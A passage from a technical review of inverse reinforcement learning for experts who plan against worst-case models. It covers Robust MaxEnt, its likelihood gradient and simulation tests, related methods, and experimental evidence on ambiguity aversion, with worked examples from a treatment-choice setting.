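Both the question about the best estimate and the trial are needed, because the first identifies only the pessimist and the second only the risk-averse doctor. Even for a soft expert, whose change in behaviour measures the penalty, before-and-after data cannot distinguish a robust doctor from a pessimist. At temperature 1, the trial raises the soft robust doctor's use of the new treatment from 27% to 88% of patients. This raises the log-odds by 3, the size of the uncertainty penalty. A soft pessimist who accepted the trial's result would show exactly the same change.

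The expert's learning also distinguishes robustness from impatience. Once the fearful doctor with $R=0.1$ is sure of the odds, the discount factor that explains the doctor's choices rises from 0.855 to 0.95, while the discount factor for an impatient nominal doctor stays at 0.855.

Stated beliefs are easy to collect, and they address the gap in Proposition 3.3 by supplying the nominal model. Christensen mentions surveys as one way to estimate this model. The answers are useful only if experts report their best estimates. A cautious doctor might instead report the number used for planning, which would make a robust expert look like a pessimist. Asking separately for a best estimate and a plausible range would reduce this risk.

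Evidence can also limit how much doubt is credible. Hansen, Sargent and Wang use detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistician with a given amount of data would confuse the worst-case model with the nominal one. With 20 patients, the best way to distinguish a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.8 is to choose 0.8 when at least 14 recover. This is wrong 5.8% of the time if the true rate is 0.5 and 8.7% if it is 0.8, an average of about 7%. A doctor who has seen 20 typical patients and still fears a rate of 0.5 would be taking a fairly unlikely possibility seriously. The doctor's actual doubt may differ from the amount that would be reasonable.

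### Why prices reveal what savings hide

In the household model, asset prices can be used to distinguish robustness from patience. A discount factor lowers the value of all payments at a given future date by the same proportion. Fear of bad outcomes also raises the value of payments that arrive when income is low relative to payments at the same date that arrive when income is high. Saving at a fixed interest rate reveals only the combined effect of patience and fear, but the prices of risky assets also reveal these relative values.

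Finance summarises these values in a stochastic discount factor, a random variable that converts each possible future payment into a price today. QuantEcon shows that robustness multiplies the ordinary factor by the ratio of worst-case to nominal probabilities. This ratio has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation close to the size of the feared shift in the income shocks, measured in standard deviations. In the lecture's simulation with two million draws, shifts of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gave the ratio standard deviations of 0.050, 0.100 and 0.202. A household that fears a shift of 0.1 standard deviations therefore raises the market price of risk, which is the highest expected excess return per unit of standard deviation, by about 0.1.

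A small doubt that is hard to detect in income data can therefore have a visible effect on prices. The original study first assumed no robustness and fitted the model to US consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996. It then found the other pairs of robustness and patience that fit equally well, and used asset prices to choose among them.

We cannot answer the other questions from prices, because an investor who simply believes the worst-case model would pay the same prices, and so would a risk-sensitive investor who trusts the nominal model. Moreover, no such market exists for most experts. No exchange quotes a price for each possible outcome of a doctor's prescription, for instance, although bets like those in the treatment example could play the same role on a small scale.

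### Carrying caution to a new environment

Observing the expert in several environments helps when the explanations predict different behaviour in at least one of them. Changing the nominal transition probabilities does not separate the fearful doctor from the impatient one, because their policies agree in every environment where $R$ stays at 0.1. Changing the reward can separate a robust expert from a pessimist by making a different model the worst case, as the bet on failure does.

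The analyst also has to assume how the expert's caution carries over from one setting to another. Economists routinely apply the same risk aversion and discount rate in different settings, but Hansen and Miao (2018) show in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* that this practice can fail for robustness. They distinguish doubts about the distribution of outcomes for a given parameter from doubts about the prior, the probabilities the decision-maker assigns to the parameter's possible values. The length of the decision period matters for doubts about the prior.

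Suppose an investment earns either 0 or 10 a year, the investor gives each rate a prior probability of one half, and the investor's doubts about this prior are represented by $\theta=5$. If the investor makes one decision a year, the expected return is 5 and the robust value is 2.83, so the penalty is 2.17. If the investor instead makes ten decisions a year, each with a return of 0 or 1, and judges each one separately without learning from the others, the penalty is only 0.025 per decision, or 0.25 for the year. The yearly penalty falls by nearly 90%, although the investor's doubts about the prior are the same.

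Hansen and Miao's remedy is to reduce $\theta$ in proportion to the length of the period. With $\theta=0.5$ for each tenth of a year, the annual penalty is again 2.17. An analyst who estimates $\theta$ from annual decisions and keeps it fixed would predict far too little caution in monthly ones. If the analyst lets $\theta$ vary freely between environments, each new environment adds an unknown along with its new data.

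### Experts whose doubts change as they learn

Before-and-after comparisons are easiest to interpret when a trial removes all doubt. Real experts usually learn gradually, and what they learn may change both their best estimate and their trust in it. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, models an agent of this kind. The agent has a set of candidate models, for instance several theories of how interest rates affect inflation, and fears that none of them is exactly right. It values an action $a$ at

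$$\sum_q\mu(q)\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb E_{p}\big[u(a,y)\big]+\frac1\lambda D(p\,\|\,q_a)\Big\}$$

Here $\mu(q)$ is the agent's current belief in candidate $q$, $q_a$ is the distribution of outcomes $y$ that $q$ predicts for action $a$, and $u$ is the agent's utility. Each term is a multiplier preference with $\theta=1/\lambda$. The agent updates $\mu$ by Bayes' rule. The new feature is that $\lambda$, the agent's concern that all the candidates are wrong, falls when the best candidates explain past outcomes well and rises when they don't.

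Such an agent can change its behaviour without changing its values or its best estimate. Take a doctor with one candidate model, in which the new treatment works with probability 0.8. At $\lambda=0.2$ the treatment is worth 5.9 and the doctor refuses it. If good predictions lower $\lambda$ to 0.1, the treatment is worth 7.0 and the doctor prescribes it. An analyst who assumed a constant ambiguity set would have to attribute the switch to a change in what the doctor wants.

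Lanzani proves that long-run behaviour depends on how strictly agents judge their models. A lenient agent blames poor predictions on chance. If its actions settle, it maximises expected utility under the candidates closest to the truth, like a nominal expert with a slightly wrong model. A demanding agent treats early failures as long-run failures and moves towards planning for the worst distribution that the true process does not rule out. An intermediate agent tests its models with a likelihood ratio, as a statistician would. If its behaviour settles, it keeps a moderate level of concern that depends on how well its models explain the results of its usual action.

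Two agents with the same utility, candidate models and standard of judgement may therefore settle on different actions, and keep different levels of caution, because their first results differed by chance. An analyst who pools several doctors' records and assumes the doctors share an ambiguity set could mistake these effects of chance for differences in values.

Behaviour may also never settle. Lanzani applies the theory to cycles in monetary policy. A cautious policy produces results that the central bank's models explain well, so the bank's concern falls and it tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain those results badly, so its concern rises and it returns to caution. A soft-policy learner given the whole record would treat this as a random mixture of two almost equally good actions, like the clinic's hedge. The order of the actions provides the missing information, since each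 return to caution should follow a run of outcomes that the models failed to predict.

The theory also matters for how analysts use stated beliefs. Lanzani cites a 2020 study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which around 40% of people held beliefs that simplified a complicated tax schedule to a straight line, but 20% fewer acted on that simplification. An analyst who put the stated beliefs into a nominal model would have to explain the gap through preferences about work or income. Lanzani instead explains it by saying that people with a wrong model are less inclined to rely on its conclusions. Agents in the main model consider only the current period's payoff, but Lanzani also discusses an extension to agents who look ahead.

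## Algorithms that learn from robust experts, and their tests in simulation

An analyst fitting a robust expert has to get the ambiguity set from a source other than the expert's choices. Mai and Jaillet's algorithm, Robust MaxEnt, takes the ambiguity set as an input and searches for the reward function. It appears to be the only published algorithm for robust experts in Markov decision processes with ambiguity sets. It modifies MaxEnt (short for "maximum entropy"), Ziebart and colleagues' method for soft nominal experts.

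### How Robust MaxEnt works

The analyst describes each state and action by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as a car's lane and speed, and in the simplest version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The weights $\theta$ are the unknowns. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Guess the weights $\theta$, and start from any value function $V$.
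2. For each state and action, find the lowest expected next-state value over the ambiguity set.
3. Put these minima into the soft robust Bellman equation to get a new $V$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $V$ barely changes.
4. Compute the soft robust policy from $V$, and add up the log-probabilities of the demonstrated actions.
5. Adjust $\theta$ to raise this sum, and return to step 2.

An ordinary MaxEnt learner does the same, except that step 2 is a plain average. For a Kullback-Leibler ball, step 2 is the search over a single number, $\beta$, described in the first section. For the new treatment, the outcomes are worth 10 and 0, the nominal success rate is 0.8 and the radius is 0.1. Setting $\beta=5$ gives 5.38, $\beta=10$ gives 6.05 and $\beta=20$ gives 5.56. The maximum, which also rounds to 6.05, is at about $\beta=10.4$, where the worst-case success rate is 0.605. If the standard treatment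 is worth 6, a soft robust doctor at temperature 1 would prescribe the new one to 51% of patients, compared with 88% for a nominal doctor.

The search makes each round only slightly slower. Let $N$ be the largest number of states that one action can lead to. For a nominal expert, computing the value function to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes time proportional to the product of the number of states, the number of actions, $N$ and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Mai and Jaillet show that a Kullback-Leibler ball multiplies this time by another factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Improving the accuracy from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles the computing time for a nominal expert and quadruples it for a robust one.

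They also allow several Kullback-Leibler limits on the same distribution, so an analyst can combine different sources of historical data and get a less conservative set. The one-number search doesn't work with several limits, and using a general convex solver instead raises the bound by a further factor of $N^{5/2}$, or about 56 if each action can lead to five states. Under s-rectangularity the solver has to handle all the actions of a state together, so the bound also grows with the number of actions to the power 7/2.

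The inner minima are only approximate, so the errors could build up over many rounds. If each minimum is accurate to within $\xi$, the error in $V$ caused by this approximation never exceeds $\gamma\xi/(1-\gamma)$, which is $9\xi$ for a discount factor of 0.9. A value function that is off by at most $\varepsilon$ then changes each action probability by at most

$$e^{2(\varepsilon+\xi)/\eta}-1$$

With $\varepsilon+\xi=0.01$, this is about 2% at temperature 1 and 22% at temperature 0.1. Modeling nearly deterministic experts therefore requires much more accurate computation. Even at temperature 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, computing the log-likelihood of paths of eight decisions to within 0.01 requires each inner minimum to be accurate to about two millionths. This accuracy is not hard to reach, because a search that halves the interval at each step narrows it by a factor of about a million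 in 20 steps.

Mai and Jaillet's pseudocode solves the Bellman equation again for every demonstration. An implementation can instead solve it once per guess of $\theta$ for all the demonstrations in an environment, because $V$ depends on the reward and the ambiguity set but not on the recorded path.

### The gradient of the likelihood

The pseudocode ends with the log-likelihood and doesn't specify how to adjust $\theta$. With more than a few weights, trial and error is too slow, so the analyst needs the gradient. The inner minimum seems to make the gradient hard to compute, because the worst-case model changes whenever $\theta$ does.

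This change turns out not to matter for small steps. The worst-case model $P^*$ already minimises the expected next-state value, so a slight shift in it has no first-order effect on that minimum. Economists call this the envelope theorem. Differentiating the action value while holding $P^*$ fixed gives

$$\nabla Q(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^*(s'|s,a)\sum_b\pi(b|s')\,\nabla Q(s',b)$$

This is a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards. Its solution, $F^*(s,a)$, is the discounted total of features that the expert would collect after action $a$ if the worst-case model were true. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

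$$\frac1\eta\sum_i\Big(F^*(s_i,a_i)-\sum_b\pi(b|s_i)\,F^*(s_i,b)\Big)$$

In each recorded state, the analyst compares the features expected after the chosen action with those expected under the model's mixture of actions. Wei and colleagues derived a formula of the same form for an expert who plans with one subjective transition model. Fitting a robust expert takes the same kind of calculation, except that the transition model must be recomputed after every change in $\theta$.

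The gradient does not exist at the most natural starting point, where all the weights are zero, if every state has the same number of actions. Every state then has the same value, so every model in the ambiguity set is equally bad. Starting from small random weights avoids the problem.

### Why feature matching needs two models

Programmers often implement MaxEnt without writing down a likelihood, by adjusting the weights until the feature totals along the demonstrations match the totals that the model's policy would collect. This is the same as maximising the likelihood if the expert is nominal and right about the transitions, but not if the expert is robust.

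Suppose the real transitions follow the nominal model, and weight the log-probability of each decision by $\gamma^t$. Multiplied by the temperature, the expected log-likelihood of a demonstration is

$$\mathbb E\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)=\mathbb E\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E\,V(s_0)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\sum_t\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty penalty. The equation follows from writing the worst-case next value as the real average minus $u$, after which the intermediate values of $V$ cancel in pairs. Without the last term, the gradient is the difference between observed and predicted features. Wei and colleagues found a similar leftover term for any expert whose model differs from reality, and they drop it when the expert's model is accurate. For a robust expert it remains however much data the analyst has, because the worst-case model is supposed to differ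 from reality.

The treatment example shows what goes wrong. Take the soft robust doctor who plans for a success rate of 0.5 when the real rate is 0.8, and suppose the analyst has to learn the values of success and failure as well as that of the standard outcome. For every 1,000 patients:

| | Recorded outcomes | Predicted from the true reward and the worst-case model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard outcome | 731 | 731 |
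| New treatment succeeds | 215 | 134 |
| New treatment fails | 54 | 134 |

The reward is already correct, but a feature-matching algorithm that uses the worst-case model throughout would predict too few successes and too many failures. It would therefore raise the value of success and lower the value of failure. The worst-case rate would still be 0.5, so the mismatch would remain and the algorithm would widen the gap between the two values forever.

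The remedy is to compute the robust policy with the worst-case model, then calculate the feature totals that policy would collect under the real transitions. At the true reward, these totals now match the expert's. But this update rule is no longer the gradient of the likelihood, so the usual convergence proof does not apply. The gradient in terms of $F^*$ is safer because it depends on the real transitions only through the states the expert visited.

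For a nominal expert and a reward that is linear in the features, the right-hand side of the equation is concave in $\theta$, so an algorithm that keeps climbing reaches the highest point. The leftover penalty term also removes this guarantee, because it can create several peaks. In the earlier example of an expert observed before and after a large study, "G is better by 10" and "B is better by 10" fit equally well and are separate peaks. An analyst who fits a robust expert should therefore try several starting points and report all the good fits.

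### Tests in two simulated worlds

Mai and Jaillet compared Robust MaxEnt with standard MaxEnt in two environments, using code and data from earlier work by Levine and colleagues. Objectworld is a square grid with randomly placed coloured objects, where the agent can stay put or step in one of four directions. In the highway task, the agent drives on a three-lane road among cars and motorcycles, some of them police vehicles. The agent can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and drive at up to four times the speed of the traffic.

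The simulated experts planned for the worst case over Kullback-Leibler balls with a radius between 0 and 0.1. Some always took the best robust action, and others followed the soft robust policy. Their demonstrations were eight-step paths that followed the true transition probabilities. Mai and Jaillet used 128 samples for each score and repeated the training and evaluation eight times.

These radii are plausible for an expert with modest experience. By the chi-squared rule from the first section, a radius of 0.1 gives a 95% confidence set after 19 observations of an action with two possible outcomes, or 47 observations of an action with five.

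The score was the expected value difference, which is the return a learned policy loses under the true reward, so lower is better. Robust MaxEnt did better than standard MaxEnt in every test, most clearly in Objectworld, and its lead grew with the radius. It also did better when Mai and Jaillet transferred the learned weights to new, randomly generated environments.

Standard MaxEnt did worse in new environments, as the theory predicts, because a penalty learned in one environment is wrong in another. It also did worse in the original environment, which is more surprising, because a standard learner can copy the robust expert there by learning the penalised reward, provided its reward function can represent the penalty. But the penalty may differ between two actions in the same state, and between two states with the same coloured objects nearby. A reward built from a few shared features cannot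 reproduce these differences, which is a likely reason for the result in the original environment.

The score measures return, so it tests reward recovery only indirectly. A low score shows that the learned reward is useful in the environments tested, but the weights could still be wrong in ways that matter elsewhere. Mai and Jaillet present the results as curves, without a table of numbers, so readers can only roughly judge the size of the advantage.

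### What the learner was given

The simulated experts followed exactly the rule that Robust MaxEnt assumes. This is a reasonable first test, since a method that fails even when its assumptions hold is not worth trying on people. But it gives no evidence about whether people plan this way, which would have to be tested in experiments with human subjects.

The learner also received the expert's ambiguity set, including its radius. Each ball was centred on the true transition probabilities, although the experts supposedly did not know them. A real expert's best estimate would contain some error, and the analyst would have to find out what that estimate was.

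There appears to be no published test of Robust MaxEnt with a wrong or estimated radius. The treatment example gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the doctor's radius is 0.1 and the standard outcome is worth 6, so that 51% of patients receive the new treatment. The analyst knows that success is worth 10 and failure 0, and infers the value of the standard outcome from this percentage:

| Radius the analyst assumes | Worst-case success rate | Inferred value of the standard outcome |
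|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard MaxEnt) | 0.800 | 7.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.665 | 6.60 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.605 | 6.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.517 | 5.12 |

A rough guess at the radius is much better than ignoring the doctor's caution. The analyst's error would exceed that of standard MaxEnt only if the assumed radius were above 0.36, more than three times the true one. A mistake about the centre can be worse than one about the radius. If the doctor's best estimate is 0.7 and the analyst uses 0.8 with the correct radius, the inferred value is too high by about 1.2.

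An analyst could also run Robust MaxEnt with several radii and keep the radius with the highest likelihood. With an unrestricted reward function this is useless, because every radius fits equally well. With a few shared features the fits will differ, but the chosen radius will depend on which features the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out something the expert cares about, they may mistake its effect on the expert's behavior for caution.

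### Three neighbouring designs

Three other methods combine reward learning with worst cases or uncertain transitions. Two of them, by Viano and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, came up in the first section. The third comes from control engineering. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Expert-Learner Zero-Sum Games* (Xue, Lian and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert who steers a machine against the worst possible disturbance. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the expert.

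| Method | How the expert plans | What the learner needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Mai and Jaillet | For the worst model in an ambiguity set | The ambiguity set |
| Viano and colleagues | For the expert's own environment, with known transitions | The learner's own, different transitions and a guess at the mismatch |
| Wei and colleagues | With a single model, which may be wrong | Recorded transitions and a prior on how accurate the expert's model is |
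| Xue and colleagues | For the worst disturbance to a linear system | Recorded states, controls and disturbances |

#### A learner in a different environment

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, the expert and the learner may face different transition dynamics, as when they drive different cars. The learner sees how often the expert visits each state and tries to match these frequencies in its own environment. The reward depends only on the state, because the best action for a given goal may differ between the two cars.

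Matching how often the expert visits each state can lower the learner's return, even in a tiny example. The expert chooses between a good action that leads to a good state, worth 1 at every later step, and a bad action that leads to a bad state, worth −1. The good action leads to the bad state 10% of the time in the expert's environment, but never in the learner's. The expert always takes the good action. A standard learner chooses the bad action 10% of the time to match how often the expert ends up in the bad state. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers its return from 9 to 7.2.

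Viano and colleagues train the learner against an imaginary opponent that, with probability $1-\alpha$, takes control and makes the worst available move. If $1-\alpha$ is 0.1 in the example, the opponent causes all the visits to the bad state, so the learner's own policy can always choose the good action and the loss disappears.

Their general guarantees are weaker. Let $d$ be the largest total change in next-state probabilities between the two environments, over all states and actions, and $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward. The standard learner loses at most

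$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d$$

compared with a learner whose demonstrations come from its own environment. In the example $d$ is 0.2, so the bound is 18, which is the entire difference between always choosing well and always choosing badly. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but the real loss of 1.8 is a tenth of it. The example confirms that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, though not that it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The main bound for the robust learner is larger still, by $2(1-\alpha)R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the case for the opponent depends mostly on examples and simulations.

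The simulations covered four gridworlds and a version of Objectworld, with different amounts of random movement in the expert's and the learner's environments. The standard learner did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust learner's performance stayed close to that of a policy computed from the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. The main plots show the best of four values of $\alpha$, which a user who doesn't know the true reward could not pick by comparing results. Performance fell steadily with the mismatch if the opponent was too weak, and dropped less if it was too strong. Viano and colleagues suggest setting $1-\alpha$ to half the estimated mismatch.

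This comes closest to testing a wrong radius, but the radius it tests is the learner's. The method matches visits under a worst-case model because the expert's demonstrations came from a harsher environment. By contrast, the robust doctor's patients recovered at the nominal rate of 0.8, and the doctor used 0.5 only for planning. If the learner works in the same hospital, the mismatch is zero, so the recommended opponent has no strength and the method becomes standard MaxEnt, with its usual error.

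#### Learning the expert's model along with the reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) builds on the observation that an expert's choices depend on beliefs about the environment as well as on the reward. The choices therefore carry information about both, which a learner can use to make better estimates from few demonstrations. The paper tested this on artificial decision processes and a transfer task.

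Wei and colleagues extended it to large, continuous problems and added a prior. They maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions plus $\lambda$ times the likelihood of the recorded transitions under the model they attribute to the expert. A large $\lambda$ means that the analyst trusts the expert's model to be accurate.

The prior is necessary because the data can't fully separate a high reward from an optimistic belief. In a test on a five-by-five grid, the expert walked from one corner to the opposite one, and the learner saw 100 paths of 50 steps. The reward was the logarithm of a target distribution that put probability 1 on the goal corner. With $\lambda=0.5$, the learner gave this corner a probability of 0.43. With a weaker prior, $\lambda=0.001$, it gave the corner only 0.21, spread the rest over other squares, and also inferred diagonal moves towards the goal, which the grid did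 not allow.

This kind of learner could in principle represent a robust expert, because a soft robust policy is also the soft policy of somebody who believes the worst-case model. But neither a strong nor a weak prior favours that model. For the doctor who gives the new treatment to 27% of patients, the prescriptions fit a believed success rate of 0.5 with a standard outcome worth 6, 0.8 with 9, or 0.9 with 10. A strong prior selects 0.8, the rate in the records, and so repeats the error of standard MaxEnt. A weak prior leaves the choice open, and on the grid the learner's mistakes were optimistic, whereas a robust expert's worst-case model is pessimistic.

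Wei and colleagues instead aimed to learn policies that perform well, using a fixed set of data. They proved that the gap in return between learner and expert is at most the policy error times $1/(1-\gamma)$, plus a term that grows with the square root of the model error and with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, these multipliers are 10 and 100, so an accurate model matters a great deal.

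They then tested two versions of the method on three simulated walking and running robots, using ten expert demonstrations and three sets of additional data. Their methods had the best results in six of the nine settings and came very close in two more. An existing method was clearly better in the last setting, where a running robot's additional data covered little of the expert's behaviour. Training against a harmful model may have made the learner too cautious there. Wei and colleagues leave finding priors that suit biased human demonstrators to future work. A prior for robust experts would have to favour models that are worse than the records suggest, specifically where the expert has little experience.

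#### Experts who guard against disturbances

Control engineers have studied worst-case planning for decades, usually for machines whose motion follows linear equations. In the problem that Xue and colleagues set, the state $y$ changes according to $\dot y=Ay+Bc+Dw$, where $c$ is the expert's control and $w$ is a disturbance such as wind. The expert minimises, against the worst possible $w$, the cost

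$$\int\big(y^\top Qy+c^\top Rc-\kappa^2w^\top w\big)\,dt$$

The matrix $Q$ gives the cost of being away from the target, and $R$ gives the cost of effort. The last term penalizes the opponent for large disturbances, as $\theta$ did in multiplier preferences, so a smaller $\kappa$ means the expert plans for larger disturbances. The best control is proportional to the state, $c=-Ky$, and the learner has to find cost matrices that produce the observed $K$.

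Xue and colleagues' algorithm fixes $R$ and $\kappa$ by hand and starts with a small $Q$. In each round, it evaluates the expert's observed control under the current $Q$ and the current estimate of the worst disturbance. It uses the result to compute a new control and worst disturbance, then computes the $Q$ that would make them optimal. They prove that $Q$ rises until the computed control equals the expert's. A second version works without knowing $A$, $B$ or $D$, using recorded data from both the expert and the learner.

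Progress slows as the error shrinks, because each step is proportional to the square of the remaining error. In a one-dimensional example with $A=0$, $B=D=R=1$ and an expert with $K=2$, the algorithm starts from $Q=1$ with $\kappa=2$, and its first estimate of $K$ is 1.25. Ten rounds later the estimate is 1.76, and after 100 rounds it is about 1.96.

The limit also depends on the hand-picked $\kappa$. Xue and colleagues prove that many combinations of cost matrices and $\kappa$ explain the same control. In the one-dimensional case, the control fits whenever $Q=K^2(1-1/\kappa^2)$:

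| $\kappa$ | $Q$ | Control $K$ with disturbances | Control $K$ if disturbances become impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (no fear) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

An analyst who assumes that the expert in the last row does not plan for the worst case concludes that this expert cares twice as much about staying on target as it really does. As in the doctor example, this error does no harm if the learner only has to copy the expert's control under the same conditions, which is the goal Xue and colleagues set.

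Lian, Xue and Nguyen (2025), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Control with Unknown States*, present a learner that does not need to observe the state. It uses only the expert's inputs and outputs, such as steering commands and sensor readings, to infer quadratic cost weights that reproduce the expert's control. They prove that it converges and illustrate this with numerical experiments. Observing less cannot make the cost weights easier to identify, so different combinations of fear and cost can still explain the same behavior.

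### Newer methods put the caution in the learner

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use ambiguity sets or deliberate pessimism, but they do so to protect the learner. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (2025) starts from demonstrations recorded in one nominal environment and trains a policy for the worst environment in a set around it. It reweights the recorded data, so it needs no simulator, and it outperformed existing methods on simulated robots with altered dynamics. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) also works from recorded demonstrations, but it chooses from ready-made policies. It picks the one that stays closest to the expert's actions under whichever transitions in the set make the imitation look worst. Both methods aim to copy the expert's actions, so they would also copy a robust doctor's caution and add the learner's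 own precautions to it.

*BiCQL-ML* (2025) learns a reward from fixed data and keeps its value estimates low for actions that the data do not support. It assumes a soft nominal expert. The paper proves that the expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward. However, a robust expert's policy is also optimal under the penalised reward, so a guarantee of this type does not show whether the learned reward is the expert's own.

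*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to modelling a cautious demonstrator. It treats the reward as random and learns its whole distribution, along with a policy that can be sensitive to risk. MaxEnt compares average returns, whereas this method compares entire distributions of returns by checking whether one is at least as likely as the other to exceed every threshold. It could therefore distinguish a doctor who dreads rare failures from one who considers only averages. However, the risk sensitivity mainly helps it learn the reward distribution, and the method has no ambiguity set. It would have to attribute the robust doctor's fear about the success rate to the rewards or to a dislike of risk.

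## Experiments on whether people choose robustly

The theory of robust experts helps explain human behaviour only if people plan for bad odds at least sometimes. Economists have looked for such caution in simple bets since the 1960s. More recently, neuroscientists have looked for it in arm movements and roboticists in driving.

### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. Half the balls in Urn 1 are red, but the player doesn't know how many are red in Urn 2. The player chooses an urn, draws a ball and wins $10 if it is red. Most people pick Urn 1, and they still pick it if black wins instead of red, as Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) recount in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*.

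No single probability explains both choices. Let $p$ be the probability that the player assigns to drawing red from Urn 2. Preferring Urn 1 when red wins implies $p<0.5$, but preferring it when black wins implies $1-p<0.5$, so $p>0.5$. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people neither wish nor tend to follow the usual axioms of rational choice in such cases. Their choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule, even though they do not maximise expected utility under any probabilities.

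In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule, which fits these choices. A person who follows it considers a set of probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over that set, as a robust expert does in a single decision. Suppose the player thinks Urn 2 could contain anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls. In the worst case, a bet on red from Urn 2 is worth $3, because only 30 balls may be red, and a bet on black is also worth $3, because 70 may be red. A bet on either color from Urn 1 is worth $5.

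These choices show only that the player's range extends to both sides of 0.5. A range from 0.49 to 0.51 would lead to the same choices as a range from 0 to 1. An experimenter can learn more by varying the known odds. Suppose an urn contains 20 balls that are black or white in unknown proportions, plus some red ones. Someone who thinks black and white are equally likely is indifferent between betting on red and on black when there are ten red balls. A maxmin player who fears that only six balls are black is indifferent when there are six red ones. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for these points of indifference in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* and concluded that ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, was only a secondary phenomenon.

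### When people prefer unknown odds

Other experiments also found less ambiguity aversion than Ellsberg's example suggests. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013), participants chose which ambiguous and unambiguous events to bet on. A large majority were neutral towards ambiguity, and many others made incoherent choices. Few consistently avoided or sought ambiguity.

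Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 participants, varying the likelihood of the outcome and whether it was a gain or a loss. They found the usual aversion to unknown odds for gains of moderate likelihood. For losses or less likely outcomes, participants were neutral or even preferred the unknown odds. In an abstract for a University of Queensland seminar, Kocher calls ambiguity aversion "the exception, not the rule".

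Choices about unlikely gains are especially hard to explain with worst-case models. *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes* cites three studies in which the usual aversion to ambiguity reversed for events with a likelihood of 10% to 30%. But a robust expert whose ambiguity set includes the nominal model can never value a bet above its nominal value, because the uncertainty penalty is never negative.

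Suppose a bet pays 10 with a probability that a person estimates at 0.1 but believes could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. The person values the bet as highly as a known 13% chance of winning 10, so it is worth 1.3 to them. A nominal learner calculates a value of 1 and attributes the other 0.3 to some extra reward from taking the bet. A robust learner, which assumes the person plans for the worst case, calculates a value of 0.5 and attributes 0.8 to extra reward, an error almost three times as large.

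The Hurwicz criterion values a bet at a weighted average of its worst and best cases. With one fixed weight, it can describe a person who seeks ambiguity in one bet and avoids it in another. If the worst case gets a weight of 0.6, the person values the unlikely bet at $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times2.5=1.3$, above its nominal value of 1. The same person values a bet with a winning probability between 0.3 and 0.7 at $0.6\times3+0.4\times7=4.6$, below its nominal value of 5. A learner that allowed for this would need both the minimum and the maximum value over the ambiguity set.

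Kocher and colleagues point out that many economic applications of ambiguity aversion involve unlikely events and losses, so the evidence may not match the theory's uses. According to *Zooming In on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Ert and Trautmann found in 2014 that unlikely ambiguous events became less attractive after people had experienced them. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning because many of the experts it learns from are experienced. In their review, *Ambiguity attitudes*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen describe the evidence linking laboratory measures to decisions outside the laboratory as limited.

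### Rational caution or a misplaced habit

People could also choose Urn 1 without any stable attitude to ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that people may be misapplying a rule of thumb. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged it, so refusing is sensible. In an honest experiment, the same habit looks like a dislike of ambiguity.

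The results of Charness and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, because an experimenter cannot easily rig a bet when the participant picks the event. If the explanation is right, we could learn little about the treatment doctor from an ambiguity set estimated from urns, because nobody sets a drug's uncertain success rate to work against the doctor.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also objected to treating the choices as rational. They argued that doing so leads to absurd behaviour, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision. They added that these models lack a useful way to update their "beliefs".

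A coin toss example shows how a maxmin player can prefer to avoid information. Suppose a draw from Urn 2 wins if it is red after a fair coin lands heads, or black after it lands tails. Before the toss, the chance of winning is exactly 0.5 whatever the urn contains, so the bet is worth $5. Once the player sees the coin, the bet is on a particular colour and its worst-case value falls to $3. If offered $4 for the bet, the player would refuse before the toss but accept after seeing either result. To avoid this change of mind, the player would pay up to $1 not to see the coin.

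The robust Bellman equation removes the conflict by assuming rectangularity, which here means that nature can choose the urn's contents after the toss. The bet is then worth only $3, both before and after the toss. Asking people to value the bet before the toss would therefore test rectangularity directly. People who answer $5 may still be planning for the worst case, but not in the way the equation assumes.

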